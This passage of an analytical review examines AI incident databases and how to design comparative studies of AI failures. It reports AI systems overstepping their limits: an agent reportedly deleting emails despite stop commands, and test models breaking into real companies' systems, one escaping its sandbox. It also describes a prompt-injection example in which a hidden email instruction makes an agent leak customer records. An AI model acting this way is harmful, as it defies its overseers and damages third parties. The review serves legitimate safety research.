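| AIID | Public submissions, mostly news reports | Developer, deployer, harmed groups, date; optional classifications of harm and technical cause |
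| AIAAIC | Public submissions and other public sources | Risk, harm, sector, system and governance |
| OECD monitor | News articles, sorted automatically | Type and severity of harm, affected groups, industry, country; autonomy for some entries |
| MIT tracker | AIID incidents | Severity, type of risk, EU risk level, stage of development or use, intent |

The contents of AI incident records depend on what journalists cover and what editors look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern manipulated media in Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about the country's election and then searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Gradual harms are especially likely to be missing. *Safe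 by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the example of emotional dependence on a chatbot, which rarely produces a single event to report.

### Does a near miss count?

Suppose an AI agent prepares a payment to the wrong account, and an employee stops it before the money leaves. The AIID's editors could accept this as an incident because their definition includes a "near harm event". AIAAIC's definition also covers events that potentially cause harm. The OECD limits incidents to actual harm, so it would call the payment a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A researcher who copied the outcome directly from these collections would therefore code the same event differently depending on the source.

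The OECD also lists as hazards many things other than near misses. Its entries for 1 December 2026 include a forecast that advanced AI could cause losses of up to $500 trillion in global asset values, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. No system had malfunctioned in either case, so neither could be used in a study of failures.

The available reports sometimes don't show whether anyone was harmed. When annotators classified 100 early AIID incidents using a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they recorded 41 cases of harm, 15 near misses and 44 unclear cases. A researcher who wanted to compare harmful events with near misses, as the Finnish hospital study did, would have to drop or reinvestigate the unclear cases.

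Severity is also hard to rate consistently. MIT asked two experts to rate the same ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. MIT attributes disagreements like these partly to incomplete reports. Several language models later matched the experts' consensus ratings at least as closely as the experts had first matched each other. However, the experts' initial agreement is a low standard for deciding which failures count as serious.

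### What the records contain about causes

In November 2026, an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. The AIID entry reproduces a notice in which the city said the cause was unknown and promised to announce it later. AIID editors can add that announcement to the same incident. In the OECD's monitor, an article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry, so an investigation's findings may be recorded separately from the accident they explain.

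For most incidents, no such investigation is available. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the information in public databases as mostly high-level, enough to classify incidents broadly and identify trends. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that media reports lack the technical detail developers would need to avoid repeating a mistake. They mention one exception, Carl Macrae's study of the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, but he could use published reports from official investigators.

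The "causal" classification in MIT's tracker mainly records when in a system's life the harm arose and whether anyone intended it. A researcher could use it to separate accidents from deliberate misuse. It would not help to establish whether a person approved the system's actions or whether anyone was monitoring the system.

Outsiders seldom know the exact technical causes of an AI failure, so annotators often have to guess. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), an early attempt to classify these causes, proposed labels for a system's goal, the technology it used and the technical causes of its failure. Annotators marked each label as "known" or "potential", and in the first 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were only potential. That figure includes goals, which are nearly always known, so the share for causes alone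 was probably higher.

The annotators also consulted the labels of earlier incidents involving similar systems. This is reasonable when making a best guess about one incident, but it can create false patterns when someone compares many. If an annotator attributes a translation error to biased training data partly because earlier translation errors had that label, a researcher who later analyzes the labels will find that translation errors share a cause. A researcher looking for combinations would need to use only the known labels or return to the original evidence.

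These labels cover technical causes, so they would not include a missing reviewer or a muted alert. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no one has yet applied a classification scheme to the whole AIID.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* assigns one main type of failure to each incident and does not count contributing failures, so its data cannot be used to find failures that cause harm only in combination. The coders' agreement on these types was 0.67, which is too low for firm conclusions by the paper's own standard.

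In the deployment example, a researcher could sometimes code condition A (no human approval) from the OECD's autonomy field, although a language model fills in that field from news reports. Condition N (an untested setting) is harder to code because journalists can find out which patients a system harmed but usually not which patients its developer tested it on. Condition M (no monitoring) is the hardest to code because the main fields in these collections do not cover it.

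Monitoring also affects which failures become known. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. If nobody monitors a system, its failures become known only when someone affected notices and complains. Lack of monitoring (M) could therefore be rarer among recorded failures than among actual ones. In the deployment example, two of the five failures were unmonitored. If two more unmonitored systems had failed without anyone noticing, the true figure would be four out of seven.

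### Using the records for other questions

The AIID's editors tried to fill the gap by asking developers and deployers to respond to incidents. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses and found that 97 per cent did not meet the database's definition of a response. Many were reactions from victims or legislators, or quotes that journalists had obtained. In the few official responses, companies said they intended to improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

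Richards and colleagues therefore propose studying responses to failures: who accepts responsibility, who demands action, and when nobody reacts. Media reports are good evidence of this. For example, coverage of fake nude images at a New Jersey high school documents what parents, the school, the police and lawmakers did.

This proposal also suits comparative methods better than the database's original purpose does, because the AIID contains both incidents that drew a response and incidents that did not. The comparison would still leave out incidents that no journalist covered. Because official responses are so few, researchers would also need to study a broader outcome, such as any public action by a regulator or company.

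### Failures without comparison cases

For a study of why systems fail, the collections contain only one side of the comparison. Suppose the AIID had entries for the five failures among the twelve deployments, and nobody had recorded the other seven. The truth table would then have two rows with cases:

| A | N | M | Deployments | Failures | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
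| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The other six rows are empty. To find the parsimonious solution, the software can treat all six as failures, because no observed deployment contradicts this. Every possible configuration then leads to failure, so every condition becomes redundant and the solution is "always fails".

The other two solutions look much more informative. The conservative solution is "(A and N and not M) or (not A and N and M)", and the intermediate one is "(A and N) or (N and M)". Both formulas are the same as with all twelve deployments, and their consistency has risen from 0.83 to 1.0. A researcher might conclude that the seven missing deployments made little difference.

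Nearly all the evidence for the formulas is gone. The twelve deployments included a contrast between rows 011 and 010, which supported the claim that monitoring mattered. With only the five failures, the conservative solution just lists their codes, and the intermediate solution drops conditions only because the analyst expected them not to matter. The five failures would have produced the same formulas even if the seven missing deployments had also all been coded 110 or 011. In that case, the true consistency would have been 5/12, or 0.42, and neither formula would have separated failures from successes.

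The same applies to N, running in an untested setting. It is present in all five failures, so it still passes the test for a necessary condition. Three of the seven other deployments also had N, but records of the failures can't show this, because they would be the same whether none or all of the seven had it. If all seven did, N would be as uninformative about failure as having drunk milk is about heroin addiction. From the failures alone, N's coverage as a necessary condition would appear to be 5/5, or 1.0. The correct figure is 5/8, and it would be 5/12 if all seven had N.

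Adding more failures does not solve this problem. Even with 500, every row with any cases would still have a consistency of 1.0.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that the number of recorded incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use AI, and how often each use causes harm, so a count alone cannot show how often AI causes harm. In aviation, other agencies collect the numbers of departures and flight hours, although *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) notes that their definitions differ. For most AI systems, no comparable figures are public. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests obtaining audit data from the organisations that run the systems. A configurational study needs more than a total; it needs the number of systems with each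 combination of conditions that ran without trouble.

Records of harmless events can be poor comparisons for records of harmful ones. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents and related systems, 303 of which caused no real harm. Most of these 303 are weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated on purpose. Real harm occurred in only five of the 285 records from such research, compared with 179 of the 202 records of attacks and failures in ordinary use. Comparing harmful with harmless records would therefore mostly show how each problem came to light. Kumar and colleagues say that the registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates or how well safeguards work.

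### Incidents that share a model

QCA treats each case as a separate piece of evidence, but many AI incidents involve the same company or model. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, and Atherton lists at least six new incidents involving Waymo's robotaxis. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked more incidents to OpenAI than to any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet.

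In the earlier benchmark, three independent deployments, each with a 65 per cent chance of failure, would all fail about 27 per cent of the time. If the three failed deployments in row 110 ran on one model and a single bug decided all three results, they would all fail 65 per cent of the time, and three failures would be no stronger evidence than one.

Records that share a source can also provide less information than the same number of independent records. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 24 per cent of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent had acted. When they treated the records as independent, the 95 per cent interval was 20 to 29 per cent. When they treated all records from the same website as a block, it widened to 15 to 38 per cent, about as wide as an interval from 50 independent records.

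### Incidents from different years

The 148 incidents in Atherton's list are dated from 2020 to 2026. In one, from February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system underestimated an earthquake in Turkey and did not send urgent warnings to millions of people. In another, from February 2026, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop. Both systems acted without a person approving each action, so the incidents would have the same code for A, although they have little else in common.

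If a newer model avoids an error that an older one made under the same conditions, the two deployments will form a contradictory row. Adding the model's generation as a condition would separate them, but it would also create more empty rows, as any added condition does. Studying a shorter period instead would leave fewer cases. Sidhu and colleagues point out that classification schemes also become outdated. A scheme that predated transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, would put most recent incidents under "other".

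The collections also change over time. The OECD replaced its older classification software with language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier entries. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite biases in the AIID: public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, but journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. A condition that seems more common in recent failures may only have become more newsworthy.

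### One fault or many incidents

The AIID has one entry for a Discord moderation system that wrongly banned more than 8,000 users, but two for scammers who used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs, one for each family they targeted. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking whether editors should count one incident or several when the same failure recurs or one model harms many people.

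Counting database entries can give a very different result from counting the events they describe. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But a few of the 2025 entries described large groups of users, so the estimated number of conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

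Automated grouping creates further inconsistencies. One entry in the OECD's monitor from 1 December 2026 covered a cyberattack against Canadian government networks. Another from the same day combined government data breaches in Canada with a British test in which AI models broke into a simulated network. Kumar and colleagues handled duplicates by hand, using published rules to merge 115 of their 602 candidate records into others.

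In the deployment example, the counting rule can change the solution. If one fault caused all three failures in row 110 and the researcher counted them as one, the row would have one failure and one success. Its consistency would fall to 0.5, and the route through A would disappear. If the researcher instead used a database with three entries for one of these failures and counted each entry as a case, the row would have five failures in six cases. Its consistency would rise to 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold it had missed before.

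### What mandatory reporting will add

Companies that must report incidents to an authority can provide details that journalists cannot obtain. The main laws cover different companies and events:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights |
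| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, such as catastrophic harm or a loss of control that injures someone |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | The same critical safety incidents as in California |

Article 55 and SB 53 already apply, and the RAISE Act will apply from 2027. The EU is introducing its rules for high-risk systems in stages, so a researcher has to check whether Article 73 already covers a given system. Under that article, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

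These duties don't cover most of the failures that a small comparative study might examine. A customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy would probably trigger none of them. They also exclude most near misses, although California requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Aviation rules are broader and require no-blame investigations of near misses, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

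Researchers may never see the reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU act does not require authorities to combine or publish them, and the American laws do not require public disclosure.

If researchers do gain access, the value of the reports will depend on the questions companies had to answer. The European Commission's template covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive causes to a final report. It also includes software versions, which would help researchers identify incidents involving the same system. The OECD's framework, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, covers whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and lists possible factors such as human error and excessive reliance on the system. It also covers the system's autonomy and the context in which people used it. A researcher could probably code A from these answers, and perhaps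 N, but would need a further question about monitoring to code M.

No reporting template can capture the seven deployments that did not fail, because their operators have no incident to report. At a workshop on AI incidents, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) suggested linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems. Researchers could also search these registers for deployments that did not fail. The registers only outline a system's purpose, techniques and responsible parties, so researchers would still have to ask the operators how the system was approved, tested and monitored.

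## What have comparisons across AI incidents found so far?

English and Chinese searches for QCA studies of AI incidents, failed AI projects or automated vehicle crashes found none. Such a study may exist under other terms, and the searches did not cover Coincidence Analysis or algorithmic decisions. A July 2026 review of AI incident analysis by Sidhu and colleagues cites studies of recurring harms and of responses to incidents, but no configurational study.

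Researchers have applied QCA to related subjects. *AegisShield* (2025) used it on 15 case studies to evaluate an AI tool that identifies security threats. *On the consequences of AI bias* used fuzzy sets to study how 225 human resource managers in Ghana respond to biased AI. Neither study compares AI systems that failed with ones that did not.

Most comparisons of AI incidents sort the failures into categories and count them. A few also record which features occur together.

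### Monitoring in 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) coded 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database against nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. They used software to search the incident reports for keywords that would be evidence of compliance.

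In 77 per cent of the incidents, the paper found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. This figure mainly reflects what the reports mention. A journalist may have had no reason to ask about monitoring, and some of the incidents happened in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the act.

The largest difference was between incidents detected by an organisation's own monitoring and those found by outsiders. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

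| Who detected the incident | Incidents | With evidence of at least partial monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own monitoring | 24 | 21 (87.5%) |
| Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders | 456 | 24 (5.3%) |

In QCA terms, internal detection has a consistency of 21/24 (0.88) as a sufficient condition for evidence of monitoring, and a coverage of 21/45 (0.47). But the coding rules treat how an incident was detected as part of the evidence of monitoring, so an incident detected by internal monitoring is likely to be coded as having monitoring, whatever else the organisation did. Mumtaz and colleagues report that the difference is highly statistically significant, but a significance test cannot distinguish a real association from one created by the definitions.

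They acknowledge two further problems. Organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, and they may fix many failures before the public hears of them, which would make the 24 incidents a poor sample of what internal monitoring detects. Since all 480 cases are incidents, the comparison also cannot show whether monitoring prevents failures.

Mumtaz and colleagues found that the organisation fell short under at least two of the three frameworks in 47 incidents (9.8 per cent). Of the incidents where it fell short under at least one of a pair of frameworks, it fell short under both in 2.2 to 11.3 per cent, depending on the pair. The researchers took this low overlap as a sign that each framework captures a partly different problem.

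Missing evidence can produce the same result. About 370 incidents counted as non-compliant with the AI Act but only nine with the GDPR, because the reports rarely contained enough information to judge GDPR compliance. Even if all nine were among the 370, the overlap would be 2.4 per cent (9/370).

### Failures between components

Many AI products combine several components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that writes an answer from them. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) examined 150 incidents in such systems, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. Every incident had a documented root cause, which few records in the public databases have.

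One study sorted incidents into 23 types of failure in five groups: retrieving information (38 incidents), generating output (31), using tools (29), coordinating components (28) and passing data between components (24).

Paul and Nandy's example of "index drift", a single type of failure, shows how a category can hide a combination of causes. A company rebuilt its document index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings, but the part of the system that processed users' questions kept the old model. Either model would have worked if both parts had used it. With different models, the system retrieved irrelevant documents and wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained. The failure required both a changed index and an unchanged query processor, and it lasted because nothing checked whether the documents were relevant.

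The study also covered three patterns that can occur in any group of incidents. In 51 per cent of incidents, quality fell without triggering an alarm. In 34 per cent, a failure spread and grew as it passed through other components. In 22 per cent, an output had the right format but the wrong meaning. Only 11 per cent of incidents had two or more of these patterns, although about 28 per cent would be expected to if the patterns occurred independently. The patterns may be alternative ways for a system to fail, or the people classifying the incidents may have tended to stop looking once they had found one.

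Paul and Nandy then ran experiments that provide the comparisons missing from the incident records. They built a test system with six components, introduced 23 faults and ran each 100 times with and without each safeguard. This is close to Mill's method of difference, because the same fault occurs in both conditions and only the safeguard changes. One safeguard, a circuit breaker that cuts off a component after repeated errors, reduced the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4.

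They also report that systems with at least three of the five safeguards recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. There are 16 ways to choose three or more safeguards from five, so a single average cannot show which safeguards work well together or whether three do better than the best one alone. The experiments also used only one test system, so the effects may differ in other systems.

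### Several weaknesses in one agent failure

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, come closer to studying combinations. They collected 62 failures of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, and coded each for weaknesses at four levels:

- control of the individual agent
- interaction between agents
- human oversight
- operations, such as logging and the ability to undo a change

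The primary level was the first one that could have stopped the failure if it had worked properly. The coders also recorded any other levels involved.

| Primary level | Failures | Also agent control | Also interaction | Also oversight | Also operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent control | 52 | – | 10 | 36 | 43 |
| Interaction | 7 | 0 | – | 4 | 3 |
| Oversight | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | 2 |
| Operations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |

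Of the 62 failures, 51 (82 per cent) involved more than one level. The table counts pairs, so readers cannot work out every full configuration from it. But at least 27 of the 52 failures in the first row involved both oversight and operations, because 36 and 43 add up to 27 more than 52.

These figures are weaker evidence of combined causes than they seem, because after almost any failure someone can argue that better oversight or better operations would have caught it. The "active errors" in the Finnish hospital study had the same problem.

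The coding was also uncertain. Language models coded the incidents, and the framework's first author resolved their disagreements. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.83 when the same model coded 363 candidate incidents with two differently worded prompts, and 0.64 between that model and one from another company. Resolving the disagreements between the two companies' models added 13 incidents that the first process had excluded.

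The paper contains something like a comparison group, although Telukunta and colleagues collected it for another purpose. They scored 35 publicly described deployments of AI agents for safeguards at the same four levels. None had any safeguard for interactions between agents, and 28 had limited safeguards at each of the other three levels. Telukunta and colleagues conclude that companies are neglecting a serious risk.

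That may be true, but a weakness that all the deployments share cannot explain why only some fail. The 35 deployments are also an imperfect comparison group, because nobody checked whether they had failed, and companies were counted as lacking any safeguard they had not publicly described.

### Association rules in automated-vehicle crashes

Researchers have much more data on automated vehicles than on most AI systems, because California and the US road safety agency require companies to report crashes. Several groups have analysed these reports with *association rule mining*, a technique that searches for features that often occur together. It produces rules of the form "if X, then Y", where X can be a combination. Three measures describe each rule:

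support = crashes with both X and Y ÷ all crashes

confidence = crashes with both X and Y ÷ crashes with X

lift = confidence ÷ share of all crashes with Y

Confidence is the same fraction as QCA's consistency for a sufficient condition in crisp sets. Lift divides confidence by the overall rate of Y. A lift of 1 means Y is as common among crashes with X as among all crashes, and a lift of 2 means it is twice as common.

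The usual algorithm, Apriori, first finds combinations with enough support. It skips any combination that contains a part already found to be too rare, since adding features can never make a combination more common. It then turns the remaining combinations into rules and keeps those with enough confidence. Unlike Coincidence Analysis, it is not designed to find only the shortest rules, so it can return many longer versions of the same rule.

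Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, studied 322 Californian crashes that involved a vehicle in autonomous mode. In the most common type, with 105 crashes, one vehicle hit another that had stopped in front of it. These are four of the rules for that type:

| Situation of the automated vehicle | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
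| Stopped at a traffic light on the approach to a junction | 0.168 | 0.969 | 1.73 |
| The same, on a road with lane markings | 0.158 | 0.967 | 1.73 |
| Turning left near a junction without a cycle lane, and giving way to oncoming traffic | 0.022 | 1.00 | 1.79 |
| The same, with cars parked at the roadside | 0.022 | 1.00 | 1.79 |

The published figures are consistent with a set of 184 crashes, 103 of them of this type, so the rules seem to leave out many of the 322. If so, 31 of the 32 crashes with the first rule's features were of this type, as were all four crashes matching each of the last two rules.

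The second rule adds lane markings to the first without raising its confidence, and the fourth adds parked cars to the third, whose confidence is already perfect. QCA or Coincidence Analysis would normally drop both features because they make no difference. Li and colleagues still mention parked cars when they describe the circumstances in which such crashes tend to happen.

The first rule also partly repeats the definition of the outcome. If an automated vehicle has stopped at a traffic light and another vehicle hits it from behind, the crash is of this type by definition. The rule's high confidence does not show that traffic lights make crashes more likely.

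A rule that holds in every crash it matches may do so by chance if it matches only a few. Since 56 per cent of the 184 crashes were of this type, four crashes chosen at random would all be of this type about 10 per cent of the time. The software generated 342,153 rules before Li and colleagues filtered them, so many could have looked perfect by chance.

### Frequent and sufficient combinations

A frequent combination can be useless for explaining failures. Daylight and a dry road probably occur together in many crashes because they occur together on many journeys. A rare combination may be enough to cause a crash whenever it occurs, but a minimum support threshold would exclude it.

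*Association Analysis of ADAS and ADS Accidents* (2025) covers 3,015 crashes of vehicles with driver assistance, where a person remains responsible for driving, and 1,085 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. It lowers the minimum support to 1 per cent for severe injuries to include rare combinations, and uses a minimum confidence of 0.6.

That threshold is too low for common outcomes. According to the article, 89 per cent of crashes caused no casualties, so a rule that predicts a crash without casualties would have a confidence of about 0.89 even if its conditions were irrelevant. The article also requires a lift above 1, but irrelevant conditions will exceed that about half the time by chance. De Souter identified the same problem for consistency when most cases have the outcome.

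The crash rules also depend on where people use each kind of vehicle. The article found that crashes with driver assistance were concentrated on highways, while crashes with automated driving were more common at intersections. It attributes such differences partly to the systems' purposes, since companies design driver assistance mainly for highways and use automated vehicles mostly in cities. Rain was present in 8.8 per cent of crashes with driver assistance and 3.3 per cent of those with automated driving, but we can't tell which kind of vehicle handles rain better without knowing how far each drove in it.

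Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Patterns Contribute to Autonomous Vehicle Crashes?*, found that head-on crashes often happened at intersections in poor light, rear-end crashes on fast highways, and side impacts when vehicles merged. These patterns could help a developer choose which situations to test. However, they distinguish one type of crash from another, so they do not show which situations are most likely to lead to a crash.

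Several studies also use the same reports. For *Association rule mining of damage severities in autonomous vehicle rear-end crashes*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 634 Californian reports from April 2018 to April 2024. Li and colleagues started with 615 from April 2018 to January 2024. If both studies found the same pattern, the second study would add little independent evidence.

A larger national data set still needs careful coding. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, started with 2,703 records, reduced them to 2,380 and sorted them into four clusters before looking for rules in each. They replaced some missing numbers with the most common value, which can make common crash features look more common than they were. They also gave each category a number so that the clustering software could measure distances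 between crashes. The software would then treat car makes 1 and 2 as more alike than makes 1 and 9, although the numbers don't reflect how similar the makes are.

Abdel-Aty and Ding, in *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*, compared automated vehicles with human drivers. Crash reports alone cannot provide the number of accidents per distance travelled, which their supplement describes as crucial to the study.

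### Tracing the causes of a single incident

Methods for investigating a single incident can represent combinations more directly. To build a *fault tree*, an investigator puts the failure at the top, asks what could have caused it, and repeats the question for each cause. An "and" gate joins causes that are all needed, and an "or" gate joins alternatives. The intermediate solution for the twelve deployments, "(A and N) or (N and M)", would be a small fault tree with two "and" gates below an "or" gate.

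QCA derives such a formula by comparing cases, whereas an engineer draws a fault tree from knowledge of how the system works. The tree can therefore include combinations that have never occurred, but it will be wrong if the engineer misunderstands the system or forgets a cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Simon Mylius demonstrated fault trees for AI incidents in 2024, using language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. The model's output can include a muted alert as a possible cause even if the report doesn't mention one, but only logs or witnesses can confirm it.

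The framework of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan is specific to AI agents. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, investigators look for three kinds of cause:

- system factors, such as the training data and learning methods
- contextual factors, such as the tools an agent can use or hidden instructions in the text it reads
- cognitive errors, such as misinterpreting a request

Suppose an agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to send customer records to a stranger. The agent has access to the records, has not learned in training to ignore such instructions, and mistakes this one for a request from its user. The hidden instruction and the access are contextual factors, the gap in training is a system factor, and the mistake is a cognitive error. Removing the access would prevent the leak even if the agent still made the mistake.

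A researcher could use these factors as conditions in a comparison of several incidents. However, the cognitive error is a step between the other causes and the leak, so including it in a QCA might make the hidden instruction and the poor training appear redundant.

The framework also specifies the activity logs and system information that investigators need to establish each factor, but these may not exist. Sidhu and colleagues note that deployers cannot always monitor the text that users give an agent, and that agents' memory systems may not keep enough information to trace what happened.

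Li and colleagues tried to trace the causes of 15 intersection crashes involving automated vehicles. They used DREAM, a method for analysing driving errors that works backwards from an observable error, such as moving too early, to the factors behind it. They applied it to the human drivers of the other vehicles, partly because the crash reports include little about how the automated vehicles made decisions. The results therefore contain almost no information about AI failures.

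The study attributed nine crashes to drivers who habitually broke the rules. Five of these drivers ran stop signs and four ran red lights, but one violation does not show a habit. Ten of the 15 crashes happened at night, compared with about a third of all crashes in the study. The published diagram combines the causal chains and gives the number of crashes for each factor, so readers cannot see which factors occurred together in a particular crash.

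### Which results concern combinations?

Some studies, such as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, record only one failure per incident when coding incidents, so their data don't show which failures occurred together. Others relate one category to another. For example, *How Does AI Fail Us?* (Zhan, Sun and Miranda, 2023) relates types of failure to the task that the AI performed.

| Study | What it reports about combinations | Comparison cases |
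|---|---|---|
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Nothing about combined failures | None |
| Mumtaz and colleagues | Incidents that fall short under two or more frameworks | None |
| Paul and Nandy | Share of incidents with two or more patterns | None for the incidents, but controlled tests of safeguards |
| Telukunta and colleagues | Pairs of weaknesses | 35 deployments that nobody checked for failures |
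| Li and colleagues | Rules with two to five features | Other crashes |

Only the association rules link combinations of features to an outcome, which is the type or severity of a crash that has already happened. The other studies count categories or weaknesses that occur together. The strongest causal evidence comes from Paul and Nandy's experiments, which test safeguards in one artificial system. None of the incident comparisons establishes that a particular combination of conditions causes AI systems to fail.

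## How could a sound configurational study of AI failures be designed?

Between January and July 2026, AI models from several developers entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents suit a configurational study better than most because the tests were similar and detailed logs record what the models did.

Developers run such tests to find out how well a model can hack. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents in which a model reached the real internet during an exercise and entered an outside organisation's systems while trying to complete its task.

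Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google confirmed its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. A Meta model entered another company's systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, whereas an OpenAI agent found a way onto the internet by itself.

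The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related problem in July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs with seven models, all with internet access that the institute had deliberately allowed. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, though the most serious attempts failed.

### Why Anthropic's four incidents are not enough

Anthropic told all four models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and a configuration error gave all four access anyway. Neither condition varies, so comparing the incidents cannot show whether either one mattered. Both would look like necessary conditions, as would any feature that all the recorded failures share.

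Internet access mattered, because a model cannot enter a system it cannot reach. But we know this from how networks work, not from comparing the incidents. The effect of the false statement about internet access is less obvious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) suggests that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had been truthful. The four incidents cannot confirm this, because no model received a truthful prompt.

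Adding the other companies' incidents helps only a little. OpenAI's case shows that this kind of failure can happen without a configuration error, but the sample still has no successes to compare the failures with. A press report quoted by Willison (2026) also links the testing firm Irregular to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so anything Irregular does in every test is another condition that does not vary.

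The study therefore needs similar test runs that ended without a break-in. Developers and their testing firms hold most of those records. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and AISI has 112 runs without unauthorised actions. The independent evaluator METR could probably select comparison cases from Anthropic's records, because its agreement with the company includes transcripts from outside the incident period.

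### Choosing the outcome and the comparison runs

The study should define its outcome narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether it occurred. For example, a break-in could mean that the model gained unauthorized access to a system belonging to someone outside the test. Visiting a public website would not count, and nobody would have to rate the severity of the harm.

An attempted break-in may fail only because the other organisation has good security, so counting the run as safe behaviour would be misleading. The researcher could leave runs with failed attempts out of the main analysis and count them as break-ins in a second one. Most or all of AISI's ten runs would then appear only in the second analysis.

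The study should include only runs in which the model had internet access from the start, since a break-in was possible in all of them. Internet access then determines which runs are compared, so it is not one of the conditions. This rule excludes OpenAI's incident, where the models first had to break out of an isolated environment.

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. In four of the runs, the same model attempted the same exercise and mistook the same real company for its target, so they should count as one case. If Google's three break-ins happened in separate runs, there are eight failures in total: four from Anthropic, three from Google and one from Meta. Adding two comparison runs for each failure would bring the sample to 24 cases, enough for four conditions by the benchmarks discussed earlier.

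The researcher should choose the comparison runs at random from a complete list, within three limits:

- They should use the same model as the failure. At AISI, nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 involved unauthorised actions, compared with one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with other models.
- They should have lasted at least as long as the failed run had when the break-in began. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company only after about 1,800 actions, so a run that ended after 200 had much less opportunity to go wrong.
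- They should come from a range of exercises. Runs of the same exercise usually have the same instructions, so a comparison between them cannot show whether the instructions mattered.

Researchers also have to check that the comparison runs ended without a break-in. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and the two affected organisations the company had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

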